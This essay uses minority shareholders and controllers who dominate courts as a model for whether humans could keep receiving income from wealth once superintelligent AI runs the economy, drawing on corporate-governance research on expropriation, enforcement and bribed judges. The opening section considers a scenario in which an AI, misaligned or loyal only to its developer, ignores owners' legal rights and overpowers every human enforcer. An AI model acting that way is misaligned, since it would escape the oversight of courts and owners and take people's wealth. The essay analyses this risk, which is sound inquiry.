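# Minority shareholders as a model for human owners when the controller dominates the enforcers

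## Human owners and minority shareholders: what is being compared

A minority shareholder owns part of a company but has too few votes to control its decisions. Someone else, the controller, picks the managers, approves the contracts and chooses how much of the profit to pay out. Some economists and writers on artificial intelligence expect most people to end up in a similar position. Superintelligent AIs, meaning AIs far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every task, would run the economy and control its wealth, while humans would keep legal title to much of that wealth and live on the income.

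Many millions of people own a few shares in companies whose controllers they could never overrule, and they still receive dividends. If the same arrangement can work when the controller is an AI, people could lose their jobs and most of their influence and still be rich. Whether it can work depends on why minority shareholders get anything at all, which corporate economists have studied for decades, though not with AI in mind.

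### A company with one controller

A share is a claim on a fraction of a company's profit, usually with a vote attached. In a hypothetical cement company with 100 shares, the founder holds 30 and 70 outsiders hold one each. The charter gives each of the founder's shares ten votes and each outsider's share one, so the founder casts 300 of the 370 votes and wins every ballot. She is entitled to 30% of the profits but makes all the decisions.

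Suppose the company earns $10 million in a year. A dividend is the part of the profit that a company pays to its shareholders, normally the same amount on every share. If the founder pays out the whole $10 million as a dividend, she receives $3 million and the outsiders receive $7 million between them.

She can get more than that if she also owns all of a trucking firm and has the cement company pay it $4 million more than the going rate for haulage. The cement company's profit drops to $6 million. Her dividend falls to $1.8 million, but the extra $4 million brings her total to $5.8 million, leaving the outsiders with $4.2 million. Every dollar she diverts costs her 30 cents in lost dividends and brings her a full dollar through the trucking firm. If nothing stopped her, she would keep diverting money until the cement company showed no profit.

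She is engaging in expropriation, in which a controller takes value that belongs to other owners, lawfully or unlawfully. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2000) list the forms it takes in their influential survey, *Investor protection and corporate governance*. Sometimes insiders (managers and controlling shareholders) simply steal the profits. In other cases, insiders sell the company's products or assets cheaply to a firm they own, keep its business opportunities for themselves, overpay executives or install possibly unqualified relatives. La Porta and colleagues add that several of these methods are often legal and have much the same effect as theft.

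Dilution is the most instructive of them. The founder has the cement company issue 100 new shares and sells them to herself for a dollar each. She now holds 130 of the 200 shares, and the outsiders' claim on the profits has shrunk from 70% to 35%. Yet each outsider still owns all the shares he bought, and no one has disputed his title to them. Similarly, a forecast that human property rights will outlast the arrival of superintelligent AI could be correct even if the owners are left with very little.

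The founder's position is common. La Porta, Lopez-De-Silanes and Shleifer (1999), in *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, looked for the ultimate controllers of large corporations in 27 wealthy economies. Except in economies with very good shareholder protection, they usually found a family or the state in control, and the controllers typically had much more power than their share of the profits implied. Controllers can gain this extra power through special voting shares or a chain of companies. For example, a family that owns 55% of a holding company, which owns 55% of a cement company, can outvote everyone at both levels with a claim on about 30% of the cement company's profits.

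### What stands behind a claim on profit

In 1958, as La Porta and colleagues tell the story, Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller treated shares and bonds as claims on the cash that a firm's projects produce, but did not explain why managers would hand the cash over. Michael Jensen and William Meckling pointed out in 1976 that managers may well prefer to spend it on themselves. In their model, the insiders' own shareholding, like the founder's 30%, restrains them from doing so. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore later argued that investors get cash only because they have power over the insiders. Investors can replace the directors, force a dividend, stop a scheme, sue, or liquidate the firm.

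The cement company's outsiders lose every vote, so they cannot replace anyone and have only their legal rights. The law may entitle them to the same dividend per share as the founder, to buy new shares on the terms she gets (which would have blocked the dilution), and to sue her if they suspect expropriation. Disclosure rules let them find out about the trucking contract. Investor protection means these laws and their enforcement, and it works by making expropriation costly. *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues, 2002) presents a formal model of how much a controller takes at a given cost.

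*Agency Problems and Dividend Policies around the World* (2000) studied 4,000 companies in 33 countries and found that companies paid higher dividends where minority shareholders had stronger legal rights. This favours the legal explanation over the alternative that controllers pay dividends voluntarily, to build a good reputation before selling more shares. If reputation were the reason, dividends should be higher where the law is weak, because investors there have little else to rely on. Countries with strong shareholder rights differ from the rest in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the law. A laboratory experiment comes closer, because the experimenters set the rules themselves. In *Shareholder Protection and Agency Costs*, payout ratios were five times larger under stronger protection. A laboratory game is very different from a real company, but the two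 results point in the same direction.

### Why the comparison appeals

La Porta and colleagues make a point about workers that bears directly on AI, though they were not writing about AI. They observe that employees and suppliers run less risk of mistreatment than investors do, because the firm continues to need them. If a cement company stops paying its drivers, its deliveries soon stop, but it can keep making cement without further help from the shareholders, who handed over their money years ago.

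Most people today, like the drivers, live by being useful. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, write that owners of capital in developed countries have historically received 20% to 40% of income, with nearly all the rest going to wages. They argue that the owners' share rises towards 100% once robots and computers can do enough that human labour no longer limits production. People who lived on wages would then have to live on what they own or on what others choose to give them. Minority shareholders contribute nothing further and could not win a fight with the person in charge, yet in many countries they still get paid. That makes them about as hopeful a precedent as the present economy offers for humans who are no longer economically useful.

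Minority shareholders are a precedent only for people who own something. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they have, according to Trammell and Patel, and 42% held no stocks in 2022. Governments could change this, and *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the proposals by how much control over capital, as distinct from income, each would give citizens. A universal basic income gives them cash and almost no control. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder on their behalf. Universal basic capital makes each citizen a shareholder, with or without votes. The comparison fits the wealth fund and universal basic capital best. Someone who lives on a monthly payment from the state has a claim on the state, and that claim is worth only what the state can still collect from whoever runs the companies.

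The minority-shareholder comparison is a reconstruction. No published work seems to state it outright, though several writers come close. In a 2024 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge considers the prospect of humanity as a rentier class, and one of his doubts is that owners have little power over managers even now. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* describes a battery company that replaces its inventor, its workforce and finally its chief executive with machines, until its shareholders are among its last ties to anything human. In corporate law, Robert Rhee's *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* asks whether an AI manager could owe a firm and its owners the duties that human managers owe them. *Self-Driving Corporations* also considers companies with AI at the top, but focuses more on the harm they might do to third parties. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel prefers a comparison with working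 taxpayers, who support retirees because paying is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating.

The analogy is imperfect because humans might hold every share and vote in a company that an AI runs, in which case the AI would look more like a hired manager than a founder with a 30% stake. But a controller here is whoever decides what happens to the assets, regardless of how much they own. A majority of votes helps the human owners only while the AI accepts the count. An AI with no shares is also more dangerous than the founder in one respect, because it loses no dividends by diverting money, while she loses 30 cents for each dollar she diverts.

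### Who expects human ownership to last

Patel thinks that it can, and that humanity's whole stake in the future depends on it. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, and Salib and Goldstein (2026) agree, and would give AIs legal rights partly to protect humans. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses the prediction, from an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, that today's shares of wealth will persist if humans survive at all. Critics also associate Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, with the view.

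The online post *On Owning Galaxies* rejects the idea that shares in AI companies will one day buy whole galaxies. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, objects that their conclusions about inequality rest on an unargued assumption that human ownership will last. It quotes several people who find this assumption strange, including the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, the technology analyst Ben Thompson, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI.

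### The objection

*On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights always rest on force, whether the force belongs to the owner, a state or some other organisation. In its example, a chief executive has made a superintelligent AI loyal to himself. The post suggests that he would not step down just because the board pointed out its legal right to remove him, and argues that citing this right would be no more effective against an AI with aims of its own.

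When an outsider in the cement company discovers the trucking contract, he sues, and a judge orders the founder to return the $4 million. If she refuses, the court can freeze her bank account, and if she obstructs the court, the police can arrest her, backed by a state with far more force than she has. On this account, even a weak shareholder is safe because the state is stronger than the controller. A superintelligent AI is by definition more capable than any court, regulator or army that humans could send against it, so an economy under AI control would lack the feature that makes the comparison reassuring.

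Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied under the post that lasting ownership is one possible scenario among many. He granted that nobody gets anything if the AI is misaligned, meaning it has aims its makers did not intend. But he argued that an AI that follows its developer's written specification, obeys national law and defers to some corporate board might preserve the present system of money and property. This is reasonable, but it moves the problem to the people who instruct the AI, since they are the controller if it does as it is told. They would command something that no court could match, and their fellow shareholders would have to rely on their restraint or their inability to agree among themselves.

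The objection can be tested against human cases, because human controllers sometimes overpower the courts too. La Porta and colleagues note that courts in many countries are slow, open to political pressure and at times corrupt. An enforcer is any court, regulator, legislature, police force or market institution that can penalize expropriation. An enforcer is dominated if the controller can determine its decisions by bribe, threat, appointment, persuasion or rewriting the rules. Someone who owns a third of a country's industry is more likely to be able to do this than the founder of one cement company, who seldom can. In an oligarchic economy, a few very rich owners dominate the state's enforcers as well as the companies.

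Such economies let us ask two separate questions. The first is whether investor protection needs enforcers who are independent of the controller, or whether well-drafted rules, private contracts and markets are enough. The second is what minority shareholders still receive where the controller does dominate the enforcers. Across 539 large firms in 27 wealthy economies, La Porta and colleagues found that firms were worth more where the law protected minorities better. Weak protection lowered a firm's value without wiping it out, which suggests that something besides the law restrains controllers, though a sample of wealthy economies can reveal little about places where one owner controls the judges. If nothing restrains a controller there, the shareholder comparison is an argument against expecting human owners to be paid. But a restraint that works on a controller whom nobody can overpower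 might also work on an AI.

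## How investor protection works and whether it needs independent enforcers

Investor protection and the founder's own 30% stake both make it costly for her to divert the cement company's profits. La Porta and colleagues' 2002 model combines the two to calculate how much she will take.

### How much a controller takes

In the model a single controller makes every decision and owns a share *a* of the company's profits. She diverts a fraction *s* of the profits to herself and pays out what remains as a dividend. Diverting money is wasteful, since she has to set up intermediary companies and run legal risks, and this waste uses up a fraction *c* of the profits. The size of *c* depends on how much she takes and on a number *k*, the strength of shareholder protection. For each dollar of profit, she ends up with

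a(1 − s) + s − c(k, s)

which is her dividend, plus what she diverts, minus what she wastes in diverting it.

La Porta and colleagues assume that the controller's cost of taking money, *c*, rises at an increasing rate as she takes more, and that it is higher where investor protection, *k*, is stronger. They call it crucial that stronger protection also raises the cost of taking each additional dollar. A fixed penalty for stealing, however large, would give a controller who had already paid it no reason to stop.

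She stops when diverting the next dollar costs her 1 − *a*. For the founder, that is 70 cents, the dollar she gains minus the 30 cents of dividend she gives up. Calculating how much she diverts requires a specific cost formula, and La Porta and colleagues try *ks*²/2. The cost of the next dollar is then *ks*, so the best *s* is (1 − *a*)/*k*, capped at 1 because she cannot divert more than the whole profit. With *a* = 0.3 and a yearly profit of $10 million, the results are as follows.

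| Strength of protection (k) | Profit diverted | Wasted in diverting it | Founder's total | Outsiders' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | $0.245 million | $3.245 million | $6.51 million |
| 2 | 35% | $1.225 million | $4.225 million | $4.55 million |
| 0.7 | 100% | $3.5 million | $6.5 million | nothing |

If *k* falls below 0.7 the founder still takes everything, and only her costs go down.

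The controller's own stake matters much more when protection is weak. Raising her share of the profits from 30% to 60% would reduce the portion she diverts from 7% to 4% under strong protection (*k* = 10), and from 35% to 20% under weak protection (*k* = 2). A manager with no shares would divert 10% of the profits at *k* = 10 and 50% at *k* = 2. If *k* is as low as 0.1, even someone who owns 90% of the company will leave nothing for the shareholders who own the other 10%.

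*k* covers anything that makes diversion expensive, so the model doesn't show whether courts are needed or whether gossip and conscience would work as well. The model also treats *k* as fixed from outside. Nobody in it can change *k*, although the founder would be $3.255 million a year better off if she could lower it from 10 to 0.7.

### The rules on paper

La Porta and colleagues tested the model on the 539 large firms mentioned earlier. They measured a firm's value by Tobin's q, the market value of its assets divided by their replacement cost, and used the assets' accounting value as the replacement cost. Their first stand-in for *k* was whether a country's company law descends from English common law, which tends to give minority shareholders more rights than continental European civil law does. Their second was a score from zero to six for specific rights, such as voting by mail, suing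 an oppressive majority and getting first refusal on new shares.

The typical firm had a q of 1.37 in the common-law countries and 1.20 in the civil-law countries. After allowing for sales growth and the controller's stake, La Porta and colleagues found that two extra points on the score, the gap between the typical civil-law and common-law country, were associated with a q about 0.2 higher. As the model predicts, q was also higher where the controller had a larger stake. A stake of 30% rather than 20% was associated with a q about 0.05 higher where the score was two and 0.03 higher where it was four, but the difference between those two effects was not statistically significant.

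The fit is loose. Norway and Argentina both scored four, and their typical firms had a q of only about 1.15, while the Netherlands scored two and reached 1.74. Both stand-ins also measure only what the law says, not whether anyone applies it. When La Porta and colleagues added a measure of the quality of law enforcement, it made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the rules matter and the enforcers do not, because the sample consists of 27 wealthy economies, most of which have courts that work tolerably well, and it is hard to detect the effect of something that varies so little.

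There is better evidence that the content of the rules matters. In *The Law and Economics of Self-dealing*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2008) described one suspicious deal to lawyers around the world. A Mr. James owns 60% of a listed company, Buyer, and 90% of another company, Seller, which has idle trucks. He proposes that Buyer purchase the trucks for cash worth a tenth of Buyer's assets. If Buyer overpays by $100, James loses $60 on his stake in Buyer and gains $90 on his stake in Seller. The lawyers reported who would have to approve the deal in their country, what James would have to disclose, and how easily a minority shareholder could sue him and obtain evidence.

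Djankov and colleagues used the answers for 72 countries to build an index of the hurdles facing James. The index predicted several measures of stock market development. They controlled for the general quality of law enforcement and argue that legal rules matter in their own right, though enforcement matters too. *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Markets Around the World* similarly reports that countries with stricter insider trading rules tend to have more widely spread share ownership and more liquid markets.

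Still, most of the hurdles in the index are useless without somebody to enforce them. The right to question James in court doesn't help shareholders if the judge has already decided to believe him. If the disinterested shareholders vote against buying the trucks and James buys them anyway, they need someone to reverse the purchase.

### Laws that nobody enforces

To separate the effect of a law from the effect of enforcing it, we need countries that have the law but do not enforce it. Insider trading, which means trading a company's shares using information that the public does not have, provides many examples, because many governments banned it in the 1990s without punishing anyone for it. Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, counted 103 countries with stock markets, of which 87 had banned it and only 38 had ever prosecuted it. Before 1990, 34 had banned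 it and 9 had prosecuted it.

They then looked at the cost of equity, the return investors demand for holding a country's shares. Investors who expect insiders to cheat them offer less for a given stream of profits, so companies pay more to raise money. The analysis used monthly returns from 55 markets, over periods between 1969 and 1998, and adjusted for risk and other influences. The cost of equity did not change when a country passed a law against insider trading, but it fell significantly after the first prosecution. According to *The Core Institutions that Support Strong Securities Markets* (Black, 2000), an earlier version of the study estimated that an enforced ban raised share prices by about 5% and an unenforced ban did not raise them.

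A government that starts prosecuting insiders may also be improving its police and courts more generally, which would reassure investors anyway. The 2002 study did not correct for this. A later paper by the same two economists, *When No Law is Better than a Good Law* (2009), allowed for the possibility that the law, the first prosecution and the cost of equity could all influence one another. Enforcement was still associated with a lower cost of equity. In emerging markets, passing a law and failing to enforce it was associated with a higher cost of equity than having no law.

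Bhattacharya and Daouk explain this result by noting that some people obey laws that nobody enforces. Without a ban, many insiders trade on small pieces of information and compete away one another's profits. An unenforced ban stops only the scrupulous ones. The rest then face less competition, so it becomes profitable for them to obtain much better information, and outsiders lose more than they would without a ban. Pakistan had an unambiguous ban but had not enforced it by the end of 1998, whereas American courts have acted against insider trading since the 1960s under a rule that never mentions it.

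Insider trading is only loosely related to what the cement founder does with her trucking contract. A shareholder who buys and holds for decades never trades with an insider and loses nothing directly. The studies are more useful as fairly clear evidence that investors respond to signs that the state will enforce its written promises, rather than to the promises themselves. But the studies don't show whom prosecutors charged, and a government could prosecute a few junior bankers, or a tycoon's rivals, and leave the tycoon alone.

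The former communist countries offer a broader test, because many of them imported modern company laws within a few years of each other while the condition of their courts varied widely. Pistor, Raiser and Gelfer (2000), in *Law and Finance in Transition Economies*, scored 24 of these countries on the written rights of shareholders and creditors and, separately, on how effective their legal institutions were. Effectiveness was much more strongly related to firms' ability to raise outside money than written rights were. Berglof and Claessens report in *Enforcement and Corporate Governance* that Pistor and her co-authors also found that transition economies differed from developed ones much more in how well the law worked than in what it said. Berglof and Claessens also cite a study by Defond and Hung in which enforcement explained how often companies replace their chief executives much better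 than the quality of the written law did.

These results are compatible with the ones from wealthy economies. A controller considering diverting money will consider both the penalty and the chance of suffering it. The rules define the offence and set the penalty, while the enforcers determine the chance. Differences in the rules stand out among countries that nearly all have working courts, and differences in the courts stand out among countries that have copied one another's rules. If either the penalty or the chance is zero, the law does not deter the controller, which would explain why copying a good statute achieved so little by itself.

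### What the enforcer stands to gain

Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer (2001), in *Coase versus the Coasians*, argue that relying on private contracts instead of public regulation assumes a judge who is able and willing to read a complicated contract and find out what happened. They are replying to economists who think a stock market needs little public regulation because investors can read a company's charter, insist on an auditor and refuse to buy if they dislike the terms. If a charter forbids "abuse" of minority shareholders, somebody has to work out whether, say, a trucking contract was abusive or merely a bad deal. Many courts lack the money, expertise or motivation to do that.

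In their model, an official must decide whether to punish a suspect. Suppose that 40% of suspects are guilty, that the official values a correct verdict at 10 points, and that finding out the truth takes effort worth 4.5 points to him. If he lets everyone go without investigating, he is right 60% of the time and averages 6 points. If he investigates every case, he is always right, but the effort lowers his score to 5.5. He therefore lets everyone go, even if he is perfectly honest.

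The government can improve on this by rewarding convictions. With a bonus of 2 points for each one, investigating scores 6.3 and becomes the enforcer's best choice. With a bonus of 5, his best choice is to punish everybody without investigating, which scores 9. Glaeser and colleagues therefore argue that a moderately ambitious regulator can be better than a judge, whose independence also makes him hard to motivate. Making evidence easier to gather also helps, which is partly how disclosure rules and good accounts work.

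The paper briefly mentions a worse case in its model, in which the official loses by convicting. Suppose the founder can damage the official's career, so that he loses 12 points for each conviction. Convicting a suspect he knows is guilty then leaves him 2 points worse off than acquitting her, even though he would like to do justice. He will acquit her even if the evidence is complete and takes no effort to obtain. Better disclosure and better auditors, which help when an official is honest but lazy, therefore do nothing when the controller dominates him. Independence from the controller is necessary in this model but not sufficient, because an official whom nobody has threatened may still not bother to investigate.

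Glaeser and colleagues compared Poland and the Czech Republic, which both gave up communism in 1989 and built stock markets almost from nothing. Poland wrote rules that strongly protected investors, required extensive disclosure from companies and brokers, and gave enforcement to an independent and highly motivated securities commission. The Czechs preferred light regulation and left it to an unmotivated office in the finance ministry. In Poland the market grew quickly and expropriation was modest. In the Czech Republic expropriation was so common that people coined the word "tunnelling" for it, companies left the exchange, and almost no firm raised money by selling new shares to the public. Euromoney's *Why Poland wins* reported about $1 billion a year of new stock in Warsaw and none in Prague. Hungary fell between the two in both its regulation and the development of its market.

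This comparison covers only a few countries, and Poland had better rules as well as a better enforcer, so we cannot credit the enforcer with the whole difference. The Czech Republic had also privatised much of its industry by handing out vouchers for shares, which listed many companies that had never sought a listing, and some of them would have left the exchange under any regulator. Czech self-regulation is more telling, because it shows a private enforcer with the same weakness as a public one when the people it was supposed to restrain were in charge of it. According to an earlier draft of the Glaeser paper, which Black quotes, the country's investment funds set up associations to police themselves, but some of the most powerful members were tunnelling and opposed strict rules.

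### Twenty-five institutions

Black, a law professor who had advised on company law in Russia, South Korea, Vietnam and several other countries, tried to list everything a strong stock market depends on. He argued that minority shareholders need good information about what a company is worth and confidence that insiders will not take most of that value. He identified 25 "core" institutions needed to provide both, including audited accounts, competent accountants and investment banks, a stock exchange willing to expel companies, a financial press that can criticise insiders without being ruined by libel suits, lawsuits that combine many small claims, honest regulators and honest courts.

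Many of the 25 are private, but Black's argument suggests that they cannot fully replace the public ones. Accountants, banks and exchanges vouch for companies and lose business if they vouch for crooks. But investors cannot easily tell a careful bank from a bogus one that trades on the profession's good name. An association of banks could expel bogus members, but bogus banks can form an association too. Black thinks the legal system is the most effective way to end this regress. Accountants and bankers who might have to pay investors for a false statement are better able to resist pressure from their clients, and he thinks a handful of lawsuits in a decade may be enough.

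Berglof and Claessens come to a similar view of poorer countries. On the limited evidence they had, private tools worked better there than public ones but often needed public laws to function. They judge that boards are unlikely to have much influence where the controlling owner can hire and fire the directors, and they find that the value of litigation depends critically on the general state of enforcement. Some evidence also weighs against relying on regulators. In a 2006 study, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer found that disclosure rules and private lawsuits helped stock markets, while public enforcement had little effect. Private lawsuits remove the need for a zealous regulator but still depend on honest judges.

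Black also asked which of the institutions a country could borrow from abroad, and scored each from 1 (not feasible) to 5 (easy). A company can list its shares in New York, hire a foreign auditor and adopt foreign accounting rules. Borrowing is much harder for a whole country, and six institutions get the lowest score: criminal liability for insiders, civil liability for insiders, liability for directors who approve gross self-dealing, honest regulators, honest courts, and a business culture in which people expect to comply. The first five are forms of enforcement, and Black thinks the sixth is unlikely to develop without them. Even a foreign listing can fail if the home government opposes it. In 1998 Malaysia declared the Malaysian shares traded in Singapore untradeable, and some of the companies then offered to buy them back from the stranded investors at a steep discount.

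Weak enforcement can also perpetuate itself. In one of Black's examples, insiders own all 50 shares of a company worth $100. Outsiders expect them to cheat and will pay only 50 cents a share, so the company sells 50 new shares for $25 and is now worth $125. If the insiders behave honestly, their half is worth $62.50, and they have given away $37.50. To get back to $100, they have to end up with 80% of the company's value. They will not see this as theft, and they will fight any reform that would stop them. When Germany and Italy tightened their disclosure rules in the 1990s, the changes were controversial partly because they shifted wealth from insiders to outside shareholders.

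Black thinks some items on the list are not essential. The United States had busy stock markets long before it had a strong national regulator, and that regulator existed for decades before it did much about insider trading. But he calls honesty in courts and regulators critical, arguing that a strong stock market cannot exist if the major players can bribe their way out of liability. He admits he cannot prove this, but he can think of no counterexample.

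### Markets that grew before the statutes

Britain and the United States, usually cited as models of investor protection, are the best candidates for a counterexample. In both countries, many people bought small stakes in companies before the law gave them much help.

English courts were long reluctant to hear complaints from minority shareholders. Under a rule from *Foss v Harbottle* (1843), if directors wrong a company, normally only the company can sue them, and the majority decides whether it does. Share ownership nevertheless spread until most large British companies had no controlling family. Brian Cheffins's *Does Law Matter?* (2001) gives much of the credit to the London Stock Exchange, which set its own listing conditions, and to the financial firms that brought companies to market and had reputations to protect.

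In *Ownership: Evolution and Regulation*, Franks, Mayer and Rossi (2009) examined company records covering the twentieth century. Britain introduced formal investor protection only in the second half of the century, but ownership dispersed rapidly in the first half, chiefly because companies issued new shares to pay for mergers. The paper's preliminary explanation is that British investors relied more on informal trust than on formal rights.

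John Coffee argues in *The Rise of Dispersed Ownership* (2001) that private bodies in America made up for weak legal protection of shareholders. Congress passed no general securities law until 1933, by which time millions of Americans held shares. Before then, the New York Stock Exchange demanded more of its listed companies than the law did, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan put their own people on the boards of the railroads whose shares they sold. In his account, strong legal protection came later, when there were enough shareholders to ask for it.

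This history fits poorly with the view that detailed investor statutes must come first, and much better with the view that investors need independent enforcers. British shareholders had few special rights, but they had courts that enforced contracts, registered title and punished fraud, and businessmen did not control those courts. In 1931 a jury convicted Lord Kylsant, the head of one of the largest shipping groups in the world, of issuing a false prospectus, and he went to prison under a general criminal statute of 1861. Investors can more easily trust a company chairman informally when he knows he could go to prison for deceiving them. Nobody has been able to show how much of that trust would have survived without this threat.

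The United States is closer to a real counterexample, because some of its judges could be bribed. In 1868 Cornelius Vanderbilt tried to buy control of the Erie Railroad. Jay Gould and the others who ran it printed new shares faster than he could buy them, diluting his stake just as the cement founder diluted those of her outside shareholders. Each side found New York judges willing to issue orders against the other, and Gould went to the state capital with money for the legislators, who passed a law legalizing the new shares. New York's stock market kept growing anyway.

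But Gould did not fully control the judges, since Vanderbilt could hire judges too. He also did not control the exchange, which responded by requiring companies to register their shares so that nobody could print them in secret again. European investors and their bankers could take their money elsewhere. The American case therefore suggests that a market can function with bad courts for a time if something outside the controller's reach can punish him. The exchange was an enforcer in the sense used here, although it was a private club, because it could delist his shares. The American record would give shareholders no grounds for confidence if the same man had controlled the judges, the legislature, the exchange and the banks.

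Mark Roe raises a different objection in *Corporate Law's Limits* (2002). He argues that corporate law is good at stopping insiders from stealing but does little about managers who are lazy, incompetent or too fond of expansion, because judges rarely second-guess an honest business decision. Shareholders may therefore want a large owner to monitor the managers even where the law prevents theft. Roe points to wealthy countries, including Sweden, that protect minority shareholders and still have many family-controlled companies. He thinks politics explains more of the pattern of ownership than company law does, particularly how strongly governments have sided with employees against owners.

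Scandinavian controllers seem to steal little from other shareholders, for reasons that a count of written rights does not capture. In the data that La Porta and colleagues used, Sweden scored only three out of six for shareholder rights and Denmark only two. Yet investors in Scandinavia pay very little extra for shares that carry more votes. Those votes would be worth a great deal if control let people take the profits for themselves.

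Roe's argument weakens the claim that good company law causes widely spread ownership. It does less to weaken the claim that matters for minority shareholders, which is that they can expect to be paid only if something deters theft. A minority shareholder in a Swedish family company has no control but still collects dividends, and the family cannot dictate to Sweden's judges and regulators. The Swedish case therefore doesn't show whether the dividends would continue if the family could.

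## How a controller comes to dominate courts, regulators and legislatures

The founder of the cement company would profit from weaker investor protection, but she has no way to weaken it in La Porta and colleagues' model. *The Injustice of Inequality* (Glaeser, Scheinkman and Shleifer, 2002) adds one by letting her bribe the judge.

### Buying a ruling

In the model, the founder decides whether to take the outsiders' money, and the outsiders then decide whether to sue. If they sue, both sides secretly offer the judge a bribe before he rules. If the outsiders win, they get back only what they lost.

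No court will enforce a corrupt bargain, so the founder needs another way to stop the judge from taking her bribe and ruling against her. In the model, she can expose him. The harm this would do him is *Z*, her power to punish. *Z* is low for someone without influence, whose accusation of corruption would achieve little, and higher for a politically powerful person, who has many ways to punish a judge who takes a bribe and breaks the deal. The judge also puts a value *V* on ruling correctly, perhaps because he cares about the law or because reversal by a higher court might damage his reputation.

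*Z* limits how large a bribe can usefully be. If the founder's *Z* is 9 points and she offers the judge 12, he can take the money, rule against her, suffer the punishment and still come out 3 points ahead. She therefore never offers more than 9. An outsider with a *Z* of 1 can offer no more than 1, but he is in the right, so the judge also gains *V* by ruling for him. The outsider wins if *V* + 1 is more than 9. For any two opponents, the victim wins only if

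V > Z(controller) − Z(victim)

*V* varies between judges, and neither side learns a judge's *V* until the case has begun. Suppose *V* is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The founder's *Z* exceeds the outsider's by 8, so she wins before every judge whose *V* is below 8, which is 80% of cases. A gap of 2 would win her 20% of cases, and a gap of 10 would win her all of them. Before a judge with a *V* of 6, she has to pay 7 points to beat the most the outsider can offer. The outsider wins before a judge with a *V* of 8.5 but still has to pay half a point for a ruling he was entitled to.

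A controller's influence over a court depends only on how much more powerful the controller is than the other side. A judge who takes a founder's bribe to rule against an outside shareholder would still decide a case between two equally powerful tycoons on the merits.

### When taking the money pays

Suppose the founder's scheme takes 1,000 points from the outsiders. She keeps 800 and wastes 200 setting it up. A lawsuit costs the outsiders 250 points. Each bribe is only a few points, so we can ignore bribes when the stakes are this large.

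| Gap in power | Founder wins | Outsiders' average award if they sue | Do they sue? | Founder's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,000 | yes | −200 |
| 2 | 20% | 800 | yes | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 500 | yes | 300 |
| 8 | 80% | 200 | no | 800 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | no | 800 |

Taking the money pays once the gap passes 2, even though the founder would still lose almost 80% of the lawsuits, because if she loses she only has to give the money back. For large stakes, the result in Glaeser and colleagues is that taking pays if the controller's chance of winning is greater than the fraction of the money that her scheme wastes. Small thefts are less attractive because the bribes cost about the same however much she takes.

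Once the gap passes 7.5, the outsiders expect to recover less than the lawsuit costs, so they stop suing and the founder no longer needs to bribe anyone. Real shareholders would give up sooner, because each outsider in the cement company owns 1% of it. If the founder diverts $4 million, each outsider loses $40,000, which is less than the $100,000 he would spend on lawyers to get it back. We can therefore infer little about a country's courts from a lack of lawsuits. If every judge had the same *V* and everyone knew it, nobody in the model would ever sue, because controllers would take only from victims who were sure to lose, and those victims would know it.

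The model takes *Z* as given, but Glaeser and colleagues point out that people can buy more of it by regularly bribing politicians, acquiring newspapers and connections, or merging their firms into larger ones. In the late nineteenth century, rich Americans also influenced who became a judge. These efforts bring the greatest reward where the courts are already weak. Weak courts also discourage powerless people from investing, since they expect to lose whatever they build, and this leaves more of the country's wealth with those who can defend it. An economy can thus become more oligarchic without any change in its written law.

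### Evidence that power sways courts

The best direct evidence comes from surveys of opinion. *Securing Property Rights* (Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shleifer, 2016) uses surveys by the World Justice Project, an organisation that measures the rule of law, covering about 1,000 households in each of 102 countries. In the median country among those with more than 50 million people, over half of respondents thought that most judges follow the government or powerful private interests rather than the law. In Mexico, over 80% thought so. The project also asked legal professionals how often corruption or undue pressure had influenced the outcome of civil cases between private parties. Their answers were around 10% in the richest countries and over 70% in poorer ones.

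Within countries, people with more education were more likely to have filed a legal claim over a contract and to think the process unbiased. We would expect this if weak victims stay out of court. But educated people also sign more contracts, so they would have more disputes to take to court even if every judge were honest.

*The Injustice of Inequality* also tests the theory on economic growth. If inequality does harm by corrupting courts, it should slow growth much more where the rule of law is weak than where it is strong. Glaeser, Scheinkman and Shleifer compared growth in income per person with the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality from 0 to 100, across 87 countries. In countries with a below-average rule of law, a Gini ten points higher was associated with annual growth about 0.9 percentage points lower. In the other countries, it was associated with annual growth about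 0.2 points higher, which is close to no effect.

They call this evidence "only suggestive", because slow growth might itself cause inequality or weaken the courts. It also tests the model only indirectly, using unequal incomes to stand for unequal power and slow growth to stand for theft, with no data on judges. I would not expect it to persuade a skeptic, but the opposite result would have counted against the theory.

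### Small fines instead of large damages

If the court in the table awarded the outsiders three times their loss, the founder would not profit from taking the money until the gap in power reached about 7.3. But heavier damages would also give the founder more reason to acquire power. In *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue that this is why large penalties often fail, and why regulators can sometimes succeed where courts do not.

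In one model, a firm can pay in advance for the means to hurt an official who rules against it, for example by smearing him, complaining to his superiors or funding his political opponents. The official gives in if the harm he faces outweighs the value he places on enforcing the law. The firm buys this power whenever it costs less than the penalty.

Suppose a factory owner can spend $1 million on safety equipment that lowers the chance of a serious accident from 10% to 5%. If a court makes her pay for every accident, the equipment saves her 5% of the payment, so she will buy it only if the payment is at least $20 million. If she has to pay only for accidents that happen without the equipment, $10 million is enough. An inspector with an even chance of noticing missing equipment can get the same result with a $2 million fine. If dominating an official costs $5 million, she will dominate the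 judge but obey the inspector.

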